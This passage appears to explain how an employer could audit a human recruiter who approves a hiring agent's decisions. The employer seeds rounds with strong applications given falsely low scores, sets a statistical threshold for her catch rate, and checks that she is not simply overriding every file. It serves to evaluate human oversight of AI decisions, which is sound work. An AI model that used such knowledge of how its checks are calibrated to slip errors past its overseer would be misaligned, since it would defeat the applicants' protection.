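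Before relying on the recruiter's approval, the employer could test whether she catches the agent's errors. Independent recruiters would prepare 100 strong applications, and the employer would insert 20 of them, with falsely low scores, into each of five hiring rounds. If she overrode the agent on at least 59 of the 100, the employer could be 95% confident that she catches more than half of such errors. The employer would also have to count how many weak applicants she advanced, since she could pass the test by overriding the agent every time. If she caught only 14 of the errors, the employer would have to stop counting her approval as a safeguard, and either give her fewer files and more time or stop the agent from rejecting people.
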